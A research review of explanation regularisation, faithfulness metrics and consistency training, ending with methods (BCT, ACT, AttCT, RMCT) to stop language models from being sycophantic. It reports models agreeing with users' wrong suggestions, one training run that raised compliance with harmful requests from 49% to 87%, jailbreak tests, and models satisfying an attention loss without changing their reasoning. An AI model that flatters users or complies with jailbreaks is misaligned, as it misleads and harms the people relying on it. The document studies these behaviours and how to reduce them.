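When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of examples with masks and kept everything else the same, the worst-group accuracy of every method that used weight decay barely changed. They suspect that weight decay produces, or is at least necessary for, much of the robustness that earlier studies credited to explanations. This fits the argument that slope penalties work only in smooth networks.

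Their baseline, the ordinary networks in the table, had no weight decay, so part of the gap between ordinary training and the slope penalty may come from weight decay alone. Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without masks, so the masks must account for their gain on the digits. Similarly, in the 2025 tests with fewer masks on the digits, the bounded method did best without weight decay.

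### Tests with and without a shift

When the test data resemble the training data, a shortcut still works, and a network that ignores it gives up useful information. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, examined this on two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. Annotators had drawn boxes around the objects, and an extra loss rewarded attributions for falling inside them. The best loss for this purpose was

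−(positive attribution inside the boxes ÷ total positive attribution)

For most networks, attributions that focused more on the objects came with slightly worse classification. People often appear next to bicycles, for instance, so a network that ignores people loses a clue that is still valid in the test photographs. One exception was a type of network whose share of attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 percentage points and whose F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, rose by 1.4 points.

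Penalising a model's explanations can reduce its accuracy. On a small set of ImageNet photographs with masks for irrelevant regions, Heo and colleagues found that the slope penalty reduced average accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while their combined method reduced it to 94.6%. Accuracy does not always fall, however. In a similar test, Ghitu and colleagues measured 99.1% for both ordinary training and the searched version of their method.

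Rao and colleagues also tested a shift in background, using photographs of birds. In training, land birds always appeared in front of land and waterbirds in front of water, but in testing the backgrounds were random. Training with bounding boxes raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Overall accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.2%.

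They then reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the loss directed it to the area outside the box. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. A rule based on the area inside the box and one based on the area outside it fitted the training photographs equally well, and the boxes indicated which rule the designers wanted the network to learn.

Experiments on text show a similar contrast. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, trained a language model of a type that was standard at the time to judge whether short film reviews were positive. An extra loss pushed the model's attribution for each word towards human rationales. Unlike the slope penalty, it also asked for high scores on relevant words. They tried three ways of computing attributions and six measures of mismatch, and tested the models on reviews from other sources:

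| Attribution and mismatch measure | Short film reviews (%) | Amazon products (%) | Restaurants (%) | Long film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Slope × input, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Learned attribution, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 |

None of the 18 combinations was significantly better on the kind of review used in training. On unfamiliar sources, some were clearly better and others much worse. Accuracy on the familiar reviews barely distinguishes the good combinations from the bad ones, so designers without out-of-distribution data could easily pick a harmful one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the learned attributions failed because they weren't trained to be faithful to the model.

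Joshi and colleagues also tested models on film reviews that other researchers had edited by hand to reverse their meaning, and counted how often a model judged both versions correctly. This rose from 73.9% without explanations to 81.5% with gradient-based attributions and absolute differences. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the same method raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar data set from 46.2% to 52.4%, but made almost no difference on edited sentences (16.8% and 17.5%). Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because there were only three runs per method and many comparisons.

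### How much annotation the methods need

Marking every training example is expensive, so several studies tested smaller amounts:

| Study | What people marked | Share of training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, artificial images | Irrelevant pixels | 5%, or 0.2% with a change in training | Network switched to the intended rule |
| Rao and colleagues, birds | Box around the bird | 1% | Worst-group accuracy rose by 12.7 points |
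| Joshi and colleagues, reviews | Words that support the label | 5% | Accuracy on long reviews rose by 6.7 points |
| Ghitu and colleagues, digits | Irrelevant pixels | 20% | Network largely avoided the shortcut |

The artificial images were grids of 25 coloured pixels. Either of two rules could separate the classes: the four corners had the same colour, or the three middle pixels in the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it use the other rule, Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images. Fifty were enough when every batch of 256 images included annotated ones. With random batches, 50 annotated images would have supplied about one for every two batches.

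Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But marking only the corners as irrelevant slowed learning until there was enough data, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

For the reviews, it mattered which examples people annotated. The result in the table comes from annotating reviews where the ordinary model's highest attribution scores were low. With a random 5% of reviews annotated, accuracy on long reviews was 92.4%, but with a random 15% it was 86.2%, below the 89.8% without any rationales. More annotation should not make a model worse, so the results probably contain a lot of noise.

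Joshi and colleagues also measured how long annotation takes. Workers needed about 110 seconds to mark the important words in a review with a known label, and 141 seconds to label a new review. On unfamiliar sources, 30 minutes of marking words (16 reviews) improved accuracy about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews). This result is surprising enough to need replication. The new labels at first made the model worse, possibly because the workers judged reviews differently from the original annotators. On the reviews with reversed meanings, 30 minutes of marking had almost no effect, and 48 hours of labelling worked better than 48 hours of marking.

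Using a list of words can take even less work. Joshi and colleagues marked every word that appeared in existing dictionaries of positive and negative terms, so nobody had to annotate individual reviews. This worked about as well as human rationales on unfamiliar sources, but did worse on artificial sentences that tested specific skills, such as coping with changed names.

The quality of the annotations can matter more than their number. Ghitu and colleagues found that enlarging the masks did the most damage, while shrinking them had little effect. Rao and colleagues could enlarge their boxes by up to 50% with almost no effect on their best loss. These results are consistent because the masks mark irrelevant pixels, while the boxes mark relevant ones. A larger mask marks some relevant pixels as irrelevant, so the loss suppresses features that the network needs. A larger box only permits the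 network to use more of the picture. In both cases, leaving some irrelevant pixels unpenalised is safer than penalising relevant ones.

Leaving an entire shortcut unmasked is more serious. Ghitu and colleagues cite evidence that when training suppresses one of several available shortcuts, a network may rely more on the others. If a radiologist masks the metal token but overlooks a text label that also identifies the hospital, the network can learn to use the label instead.

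## Does training on explanations make them more faithful or clearer?

Training on explanations changes both a network and its attributions. The network can become more accurate while the attributions describe it less faithfully, or the attributions can look more plausible while the network keeps using the same features. Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness separately from accuracy and plausibility.

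### Deleting and keeping the highlighted features

Most faithfulness tests change the input and record the effect on the output. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the highlighted words lowers the probability of the model's answer. Sufficiency measures how much of that probability remains when the input contains only those words.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.5, so deleting every word lowers the probability by 0.4. Deleting only the highlighted words lowers it to 0.7, which is half of the possible fall, so the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only those words gives 0.8, which avoids three quarters of the fall, so the normalised sufficiency is 0.75. Dividing by the possible fall matters because some models give an empty text a probability near 0.9, so deleting words can lower the probability only slightly,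 however good the explanation is.

With images, researchers often delete pixels step by step. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, use a score that compares two orders of deletion:

score = sum over steps i of (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i steps of deleting the most important pixels first, and 0 if it does not. Lᵢ is the same for deleting the least important pixels first. If the ranking is faithful, the answer changes early when the most important pixels are deleted first and late when the least important are. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of 0.17, so the early deletions count the most.

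These tests can mislead. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough for the model's prediction, then deleting "superb" alone doesn't change the output. An explanation that highlights only "superb" therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the model uses the word. Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in training, such as photographs with grey holes, and the output may change because of the damage rather than the missing information. This is a particular problem when comparing networks trained differently, because a network that saw masked images in training will be less affected by the holes, so its score can change for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

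Nor does a high score mean that the network uses the right features, since a faithful attribution may highlight a hospital's metal token.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, propose a test that doesn't delete any of the input, for networks whose output is exactly invariant to some transformation. If shifting a heartbeat recording in time leaves the prediction unchanged, the part highlighted by the explanation should shift by the same amount. Their score is the cosine similarity between the explanation of the transformed input and the transformed explanation of the original, averaged over the transformations. In one of their examples, a network gives a picture of a T-shirt the same probability before and after a transformation, but a common attribution method highlights different parts.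 A map that gives every feature the same score passes the test perfectly without describing the network, so passing is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

### How to satisfy the loss without changing the reasons

An explanation loss constrains only the attribution that its designers chose, and attention in language models shows how a network can exploit this. A transformer processes text in layers. Each position in the text starts with information about one word, and in every layer it takes in information from the other positions, in proportions called attention weights. The top layer's weights are a convenient attribution because they are quick to compute, but by that layer each position holds a mixture of information from many words.

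Suppose annotators mark "charming" as the reason a review is positive, but the model has learned to rely on the name of a popular studio. Let x₁ stand for the studio's name and x₂ for "charming". A lower layer can copy x₁ into the position of "charming", and the top layer can put all its attention on that position. The explanation loss then falls to zero, but the output equals x₁, so its derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂.

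An attribution that covers all the layers would reveal the copying in this example. But such attributions can also miss an input's influence. For example, if a function is flat at the training examples and steep between them, its input gradient is zero at those examples even though the output depends on the input.

### Guided and unguided attributions

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested for evasion by training a model to match human rationales with one attribution method, then examining it with others. The loss penalised the absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale. A heuristic supplied the rationale for each of the 6,920 short film reviews in the training set, and the main classification results are averages over 15 runs.

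They guided the model with one of three attributions. Top-layer attention is local, since it covers a single layer. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and gradient × input are global. They used two more global methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking, because these take too much computation to use during training, although they had done best in the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on the ordinary model.

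The table shows the plausibility of each attribution on held-out reviews like those in training. Plausibility here is the percentage chance that a random word from the rationale scores higher than a random word outside it, so random scores would give 50.

| Guided attribution | Attention | Rollout | Slope × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
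| Attention, penalty | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, penalty | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Slope × input, penalty | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Attention, constraint | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, constraint | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Slope × input, constraint | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Guiding attention with an ordinary penalty raised attention's plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6. The plausibility of ALTI attributions rose by 5.5 points, and that of the other attributions hardly changed. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer, they found that only the top one had changed. We would expect this if the model still used the same words and mixed their information in the layers below.

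When the penalty was applied to rollout or slope × input, it barely changed even the attribution it guided. Penalties on these attributions are harder to satisfy by rearranging one layer, and the researchers had chosen a penalty weight between 0.6 and 1.4 to keep classification good. The explanation loss for rollout stayed at 0.064, although a model trained on that loss alone reached 0.032. Larger weights reduced the explanation loss but raised the classification loss, more steeply than with attention.

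They therefore turned the penalty into a constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier to force the explanation loss close to the lowest value they had found possible. Under this constraint, guiding rollout raised the scores of every attribution in the table, including DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3. The model now seemed to rely more on the marked words. Constraining attention still had little effect on most of the other attributions.

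### What this means for the gains on unfamiliar data

The models that relied more on the marked words were also worse classifiers. These are the F1 scores, averaged over runs, on familiar reviews and on four unfamiliar sources (long film reviews, two other collections of film reviews, and reviews of businesses):

| Guided attribution | Familiar reviews | Average of unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
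| None | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Attention, penalty | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, penalty | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Slope × input, penalty | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Attention, constraint | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, constraint | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Slope × input, constraint | 91.6 | 82.0 |

The small gains on unfamiliar sources came from models whose unguided attributions had hardly changed, so greater reliance on the marked words is a poor explanation for the gains. The plausibility of a trained model's attributions also did not predict how well it classified unfamiliar reviews, whether Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility on familiar reviews or on the unfamiliar ones.

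The gains may instead come from avoiding bad training runs. On the long film reviews, guiding attention raised the average score from 91.0 to 93.1 and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 to 2.4. Almost any added loss might have this effect. Training a model to match randomly chosen words would help to show whether the content of the rationales matters. Even with 15 runs, the 2.1-point gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points. It is also much smaller than the 6.4 points that Joshi and colleagues reported from three runs with the same kind of loss on long film reviews.

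These results don't show that relying on good reasons is harmful. The constraint was extreme, pushing the explanation loss almost as low as it would go. Sentiment often depends on words that a rationale may leave out, such as "but" or "hardly", and a model that neglects them will misread some reviews. A moderate increase in reliance might still help, and Ferreira and colleagues call for work on how much reliance is desirable. They also tested only one task and one pretrained model.

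### Masks as training data or as targets for attributions

Text rationales rarely give certain knowledge of which words a model should use. Dembinsky and colleagues built an artificial image collection where they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the item. In three versions of the collection, they added a shortcut:

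- a patch, which is a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background whose content goes with the type of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole image

The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version. In the main test it was random, so it matched only 10% of the time. Each version had 20,000 training images and 5,000 images in each test set. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

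They compared four auxiliary objectives, all of which use a mask of the clothing. Two of them change the training images:

- Sufficiency trains the network to give the right label when the program replaces everything outside the item with an average colour.
- Uncertainty trains it to give all ten classes equal probability when the program covers the item.

The other two act on the input-gradient attribution, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1:

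- Invariance penalises the total attribution outside the item. Despite its name, it doesn't compare outputs under a transformation.
- Alignment penalises one minus the cosine similarity between the attribution and the mask.

Suppose an image has four pixels and the item covers the first two. The attributions (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0, 0.3, 0) both put 0.3 outside the item, so their Invariance losses are equal. Their Alignment losses are 0.10 and 0.35, because Alignment also penalises uneven attribution within the item. It may be reasonable for a network to focus on one part, such as a sleeve, so Alignment is a stricter requirement than avoiding the background.

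Dembinsky and colleagues then measured four properties of the trained networks: accuracy with random shortcuts, reliance, plausibility, and faithfulness. To measure reliance, they subtracted a network's accuracy on images containing only the shortcut from its accuracy on images containing only the item. Their main measure of plausibility was the share of attribution inside the mask, and for faithfulness they used the deletion score described earlier. They computed the explanations with six methods, three based on gradients and three based on altering parts of the image.

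### Better behaviour or better-looking explanations

Sufficiency improved accuracy most, with average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points, while uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency was most effective with patches and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, where masking removes the shortcut and leaves the item intact. In those settings, it also made models rely less on the shortcut and more on the item. It was less effective with the colour tint, which also covers the item and so remains after masking.

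The two attribution losses raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but raised the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 points. The larger gain is partly due to the measure's close resemblance to the training loss. For the input gradient, the share inside the mask is one minus the Invariance loss, apart from a small difference in which class the attribution explains. Plausibility improved similarly for the other gradient-based methods, but the gains were smaller and less consistent for the methods that alter the image. As with the text models, the improvement was greatest for explanations close to the one guided during training.

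Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. Agreement with a mask may be a reasonable sign of good reasoning in an ordinary network, but it is a weaker sign in a network trained to produce that agreement.

None of the objectives reliably improved faithfulness. The attribution losses sometimes raised the deletion scores of gradient-based explanations, but not consistently across shortcuts and architectures. The sufficiency objective often lowered the ResNet's scores. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, this objective made the ResNet more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the scores fell for all six explanation methods.

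A similar case arose with patches at 95% when the researchers combined all four objectives. Accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved, but the deletion scores fell. This may be because training moved the explanations towards the clothing further than it moved the network. The test may also favour networks that rely on a small patch, because deleting a few pixels changes their answer. A network that recognises a coat from its whole outline may keep its answer after losing the same number of pixels. Since early deletions have the most weight, its explanation can score lower without being a worse description.

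The test also filled the deleted pixels with the same average colour that Sufficiency had used for its masks, so networks trained with Sufficiency had already processed images with such holes. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because filling the pixels with random noise instead gave similar overall results.

These results seem less favourable to attribution losses than earlier experiments, in which slope penalties produced large gains. Part of the difference is that the averages include weak shortcuts, which leave little to correct. The attribution losses may also have been too weak in some runs, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 1, and the Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. However, they report that small weights already changed the explanations and that larger ones added little. They chose each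 penalty weight by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, which probably inflates all the gains slightly.

The comparison supports using masks as training data when designers can separate the shortcut from the object. Masks in real datasets are less exact than the ones in this comparison, and a mask that cuts off part of the object would teach the network to classify damaged images.

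### Stable explanations

Other auxiliary losses don't need human rationales and target properties that might make explanations easier to use, such as stability, sparsity or simplicity. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) train for stability, so that tiny changes to the input can't change the explanation much. Without such training, someone can alter an image imperceptibly and make an attribution method highlight almost anything.

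Their method considers every input within a distance ε of a training example. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for the slope of the loss with respect to each feature, then penalises the gap between them:

total loss = task loss + λ × sum over features of (upper limit − lower limit)

The function 3x² − 2x³ satisfies the ordinary slope penalty because it is flat at x = 0, but its slope ranges from −0.66 to 0.54 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. The gap between the highest and lowest slope is 1.2, so a penalty on that gap is not zero. Only a function with a constant slope has no gap, so a very strong penalty of this kind produces a linear network.

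The calculated limits are wider than the true range, but they are guaranteed to contain it, and computing them takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Designers can therefore prove that no small change to an input will produce a given false explanation. In most of the tests, the proofs were useful only for networks trained with this loss. Wicker and colleagues found that this training did not lower accuracy on two financial data sets, but lowered it by 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on skin images. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about two points for each increase of 0.01 in ε.

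A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since one that never changes is perfectly stable whatever the network does. But this loss changes the network itself. If it makes the network nearly linear around an input, the gradient at that input also describes the network's behaviour nearby, which makes it a more faithful explanation over that small region.

Wicker and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal bias by corrupting the labels in favour of one group and measuring what share of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature, such as gender. This share was larger with their training than with other methods. That is encouraging, but these networks could also have relied more on the feature, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations themselves were better. Wicker and colleagues also describe the explanations for medical images as sparser and more intuitive, but they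 judged this by looking at examples.

### Sparse and simple explanations

Saliency-guided training, which Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi introduced in 2021, aims to reduce noise in attributions. It masks the input features with the smallest gradients during training and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the masked and original inputs. The network learns not to rely on those features, which should concentrate attribution on the rest. The masking resembles the deletion test, so a better deletion score may partly reflect the network's training on masked inputs.

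Tree regularisation aims for simplicity instead. It fits a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input, to imitate the network, and penalises the network by the average number of questions the tree needs to reach an answer. This number changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. A second network therefore learns to estimate it from the main network's weights, and training uses the gradient of the estimate.

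A short decision tree is easy to follow, so it is a more direct way to pursue clarity than a sparse heat map. But a short tree isn't necessarily faithful to the network. If a tree with four questions agrees with the network on 95% of inputs, it is wrong about what the network does on the other 5%, which may be the cases people most want to understand.

### Explanations in terms of concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts properties that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those properties alone. This makes the last step faithful by design, because that step has no other input. The predicted values can still carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, if the model gives "striped wings" a value of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, the last step can use the difference, although a person would read both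 as "probably striped".

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) adds two losses. The first trains the model on an auxiliary task, predicting the species directly from the features used to predict the concepts. The model does not use this extra prediction at test time, so its final answer still depends only on the concepts. The second makes the features of two images similar when they share a concept and unrelated when they do not.

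On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard concept model that learned both steps together was 80.1% accurate, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary network. Adding the auxiliary task raised the concept model's accuracy to 83.6%, and adding the loss on the features raised it further to 84.1%. That loss also increased the accuracy of the concepts from 93.9% to 97.3%. When the researchers gave each species a typical background colour in training and weakened the link in testing, the ordinary network was 27.7% accurate, the standard concept model 32.9%, and the concept model with both losses 36.2%.

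They tested for leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no. Accuracy fell only from 84.1% to 84.0% when they rounded at test time, and to 83.2% when they also rounded during training, so little of the performance seems to depend on hidden information. This is some evidence that the concepts explain the final answer, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at each concept. A model could still infer "webbed feet" from water in the background.

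Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou treat more accurate concepts as a sign of better interpretability. People may find correct concepts more useful than wrong ones, but each bird photograph comes with 312 concepts, far more than anyone can take in at once. They also simulated a supervisor who corrects wrong concepts, accounting for how sure annotators had been about each one. This measures how much the corrections help the model, not how well the supervisor understands it.

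### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) explains individual neurons by how strongly they support a statement such as "the image shows a 3". The method gives each image in a set an equal starting probability, then multiplies that probability by e raised to the neuron's activation on the image. The strength of the neuron's support is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which this changes the statement's odds. If half the images show a 3 and the neuron's activation is 2 on those and 0 on the rest, the odds rise from 1 to e², so the strength is 1.

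The auxiliary loss sums e^(−strength) over the ten digits, where strength measures how well a digit's output neuron supports that digit. A network trained with this loss recognised handwritten digits about as accurately as one trained without it (99.12% and 99.11%).

To test faithfulness, they altered neurons instead of pixels. They chose the 20 neurons in a hidden layer with the strongest effect according to the explanation, pushed their activations far in the other direction, and checked whether the answer changed to a chosen digit. This succeeded 60% to 80% of the time for every digit with the loss, but less than 60% of the time for six of the ten digits without it. Attacks that altered the images to cause errors were also less effective with the loss. At one attack strength, accuracy was 78.6% with the loss and 69.9% without it.

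This is the most direct evidence here that an auxiliary loss can make explanations more faithful, but it comes from one small network and an easy task. The loss acts only on the output neurons and rewards higher outputs for the right digit, so it works much like a second classification loss. The benefits may come from wider margins between digits rather than anything specific to explanations. A second version of the loss raised the success rate to well above 90% for nine digits but gave no extra protection against attacks, so making explanations more faithful doesn't necessarily make a network more robust.

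### Evidence from people

An explanation's clarity depends on whether people understand it, so computed measures are only proxies for clarity. Crabbé and van der Schaar distinguish these measures from human-centred evaluation, such as testing whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Wicker and colleagues, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, and Hornischer and Leitgeb base their main claims on computed measures, so their results don't establish that people would understand the trained networks better.

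A study could show people explanations from networks trained with and without an auxiliary loss, then ask them to predict each network's answer after a specified change to the input. How quickly they answer would indicate how clear the explanations are. Their accuracy would depend on both clarity and faithfulness, since a clear but unfaithful explanation quickly leads people to the wrong prediction.

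## Can language models be trained to ignore irrelevant cues?

Language models often change an answer because a user states an opinion. Suppose a model answers C to the prompt "What is −8 × −4? (A) −4 (B) 4 (C) 32 (D) −32". If the user adds "I think the answer is B" before the question, the model may switch to B. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. The added sentence is a cue because it points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

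*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance. If g adds a user's opinion to a prompt x, the model f should give the same answer as before, f(gx) = f(x), just as a photograph of a dog should keep its label after a small rotation. A wrong answer to gx might look like an ordinary mistake, and the opinion's influence becomes visible only when someone compares that answer with the answer to x. Consistency training makes this comparison part of the loss and, as with images, doesn't require the correct answer.

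### Four things to match

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches the text of the answer. The model first answers the plain question, and the program saves this answer. Training then raises the probability of the saved answer when the prompt includes the cue. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with the saved answer as the label:

−log(probability of the saved answer, given the prompt with the cue)

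Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations. For each token (a word or word fragment), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The loss is

average over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

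Here h is the residual stream of the model in training, and h₀ is that of the original model, which a stop-gradient holds fixed.

The average covers only the longest ending the two prompts share. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the plain prompt, and Irpan and colleagues found that training at all positions was unstable. When the cue comes first, the shared ending contains the whole question. The cue can affect the activations of every token in it, because this kind of transformer computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. When the cue comes last, the shared ending may be only a closing marker, which leaves ACT almost nothing to train on.

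*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents attention consistency training (AttCT), which trains a model to match its attention weights on a prompt with and without the cue. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. AttCT compares each head's weights for the tokens that both prompts share, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence averages how far each of two distributions is from their midpoint, and is zero only when they are the same.

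Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) constrains only how often the model gives the cued answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, designed it so that the rest of the response, including any mention of the cue, could vary freely. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the program samples answers, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, give the reward as

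−(p − p₀)(y − p)

where p is the share of sampled answers that give the cued letter when the cue is present, p₀ is the share without the cue, and y is 1 for an answer that gives the cued letter and 0 for any other. Suppose the model answers B 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. An answer of B then earns −0.16 and any other answer earns 0.24, so B becomes less common. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

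BCT, ACT and AttCT take their targets from the original model, so a constant output does not minimise their losses. A constant output can satisfy RMCT, because a model that answers D to every question has equal rates with and without any cue. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, both models collapsed under RMCT when the learning rate was too high, giving the same letter for almost every question.

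### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on plain prompts. They then ran the model on the prompts with cues and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every layer and every token of the prompt. This technique is called activation patching, and here it imitates a model whose ACT loss is zero.

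The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time with patching and 49% of the time without it. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. The 86% is probably close to the maximum, because the model answers 61% of plain questions correctly, and if its mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong options, it will pick the suggested one about 13% of the time by chance.

The researchers then trained five models on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They compared BCT and ACT with two alternatives. One was training on stale data, meaning target answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the uncued answer more likely and the model's current answer to the cued prompt less likely. In each cell below, the first number is how often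 the model avoided the wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions:

| Training | Gemma 2 2B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
| Stale data | 61.8 / 52.8 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 / 60.9 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 89.6 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

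BCT and ACT had similar effects on the Gemma models and reduced accuracy only slightly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, BCT gained only three points, and ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. By the same estimate as before, a fully invariant Flash would avoid the suggestion about 97% of the time, so neither method came close. Gemma 2 2B trained with ACT also remained far below the 86% that patching achieved, so training reduced the difference in activations without removing its effect.

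Training on stale data from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Flash's accuracy by 24 points. BCT avoids this problem because the model generates its own targets, so the targets are never worse than what the model can already do. The drop was this large partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo was so outdated, and data from a more recent model might do less damage.

Irpan and colleagues also tested both methods against jailbreaks, in which added text such as a role-play disguises a harmful request. They found that BCT blocked more jailbreaks than ACT but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

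Gautam and colleagues compared BCT, ACT and AttCT on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured how much more often a model gives the suggested answer when the cue is present. On new questions, AttCT reduced this difference to about 2% of its original size on average and did much better than BCT. However, according to Gupta and colleagues' reading of the test code, these questions used the same cue wordings as the training data, so the result doesn't show that AttCT protects against other kinds of cue.

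They also found that training on one problem could improve or worsen the model's behavior on others. BCT with jailbreak prompts reduced the same measure of sycophancy by more than half in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. But when they used BCT to keep the model calm after repeated rejections by a user, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

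### Cues that are right

These experiments tested only cues that name a wrong answer. Users are sometimes right, and invariance is the correct goal only if their opinions carry no information. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and A and D 0.1 each, and a user suggests B. The user is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks each wrong option equally often. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply the probability of B by 0.7 and the others by 0.1, then rescale. B rises to 0.75 and C falls to 0.18, so the model should switch to B. If the user is guessing at random, the probabilities should not change.

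Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training preserves the influence of correct cues. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The cue was a suggested answer placed before each question, and it was correct for 239 of the questions. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

All four methods worked on the cue they trained against. The table shows how often a wrong cue changed an answer that the model had got right without it. "Other cues" is the average over five kinds that were not in the training data, such as a misleading argument or a wrong answer that the model appears to have given earlier in the conversation:

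| Training | Gemma, trained cue (%) | Gemma, other cues (%) | Llama, trained cue (%) | Llama, other cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

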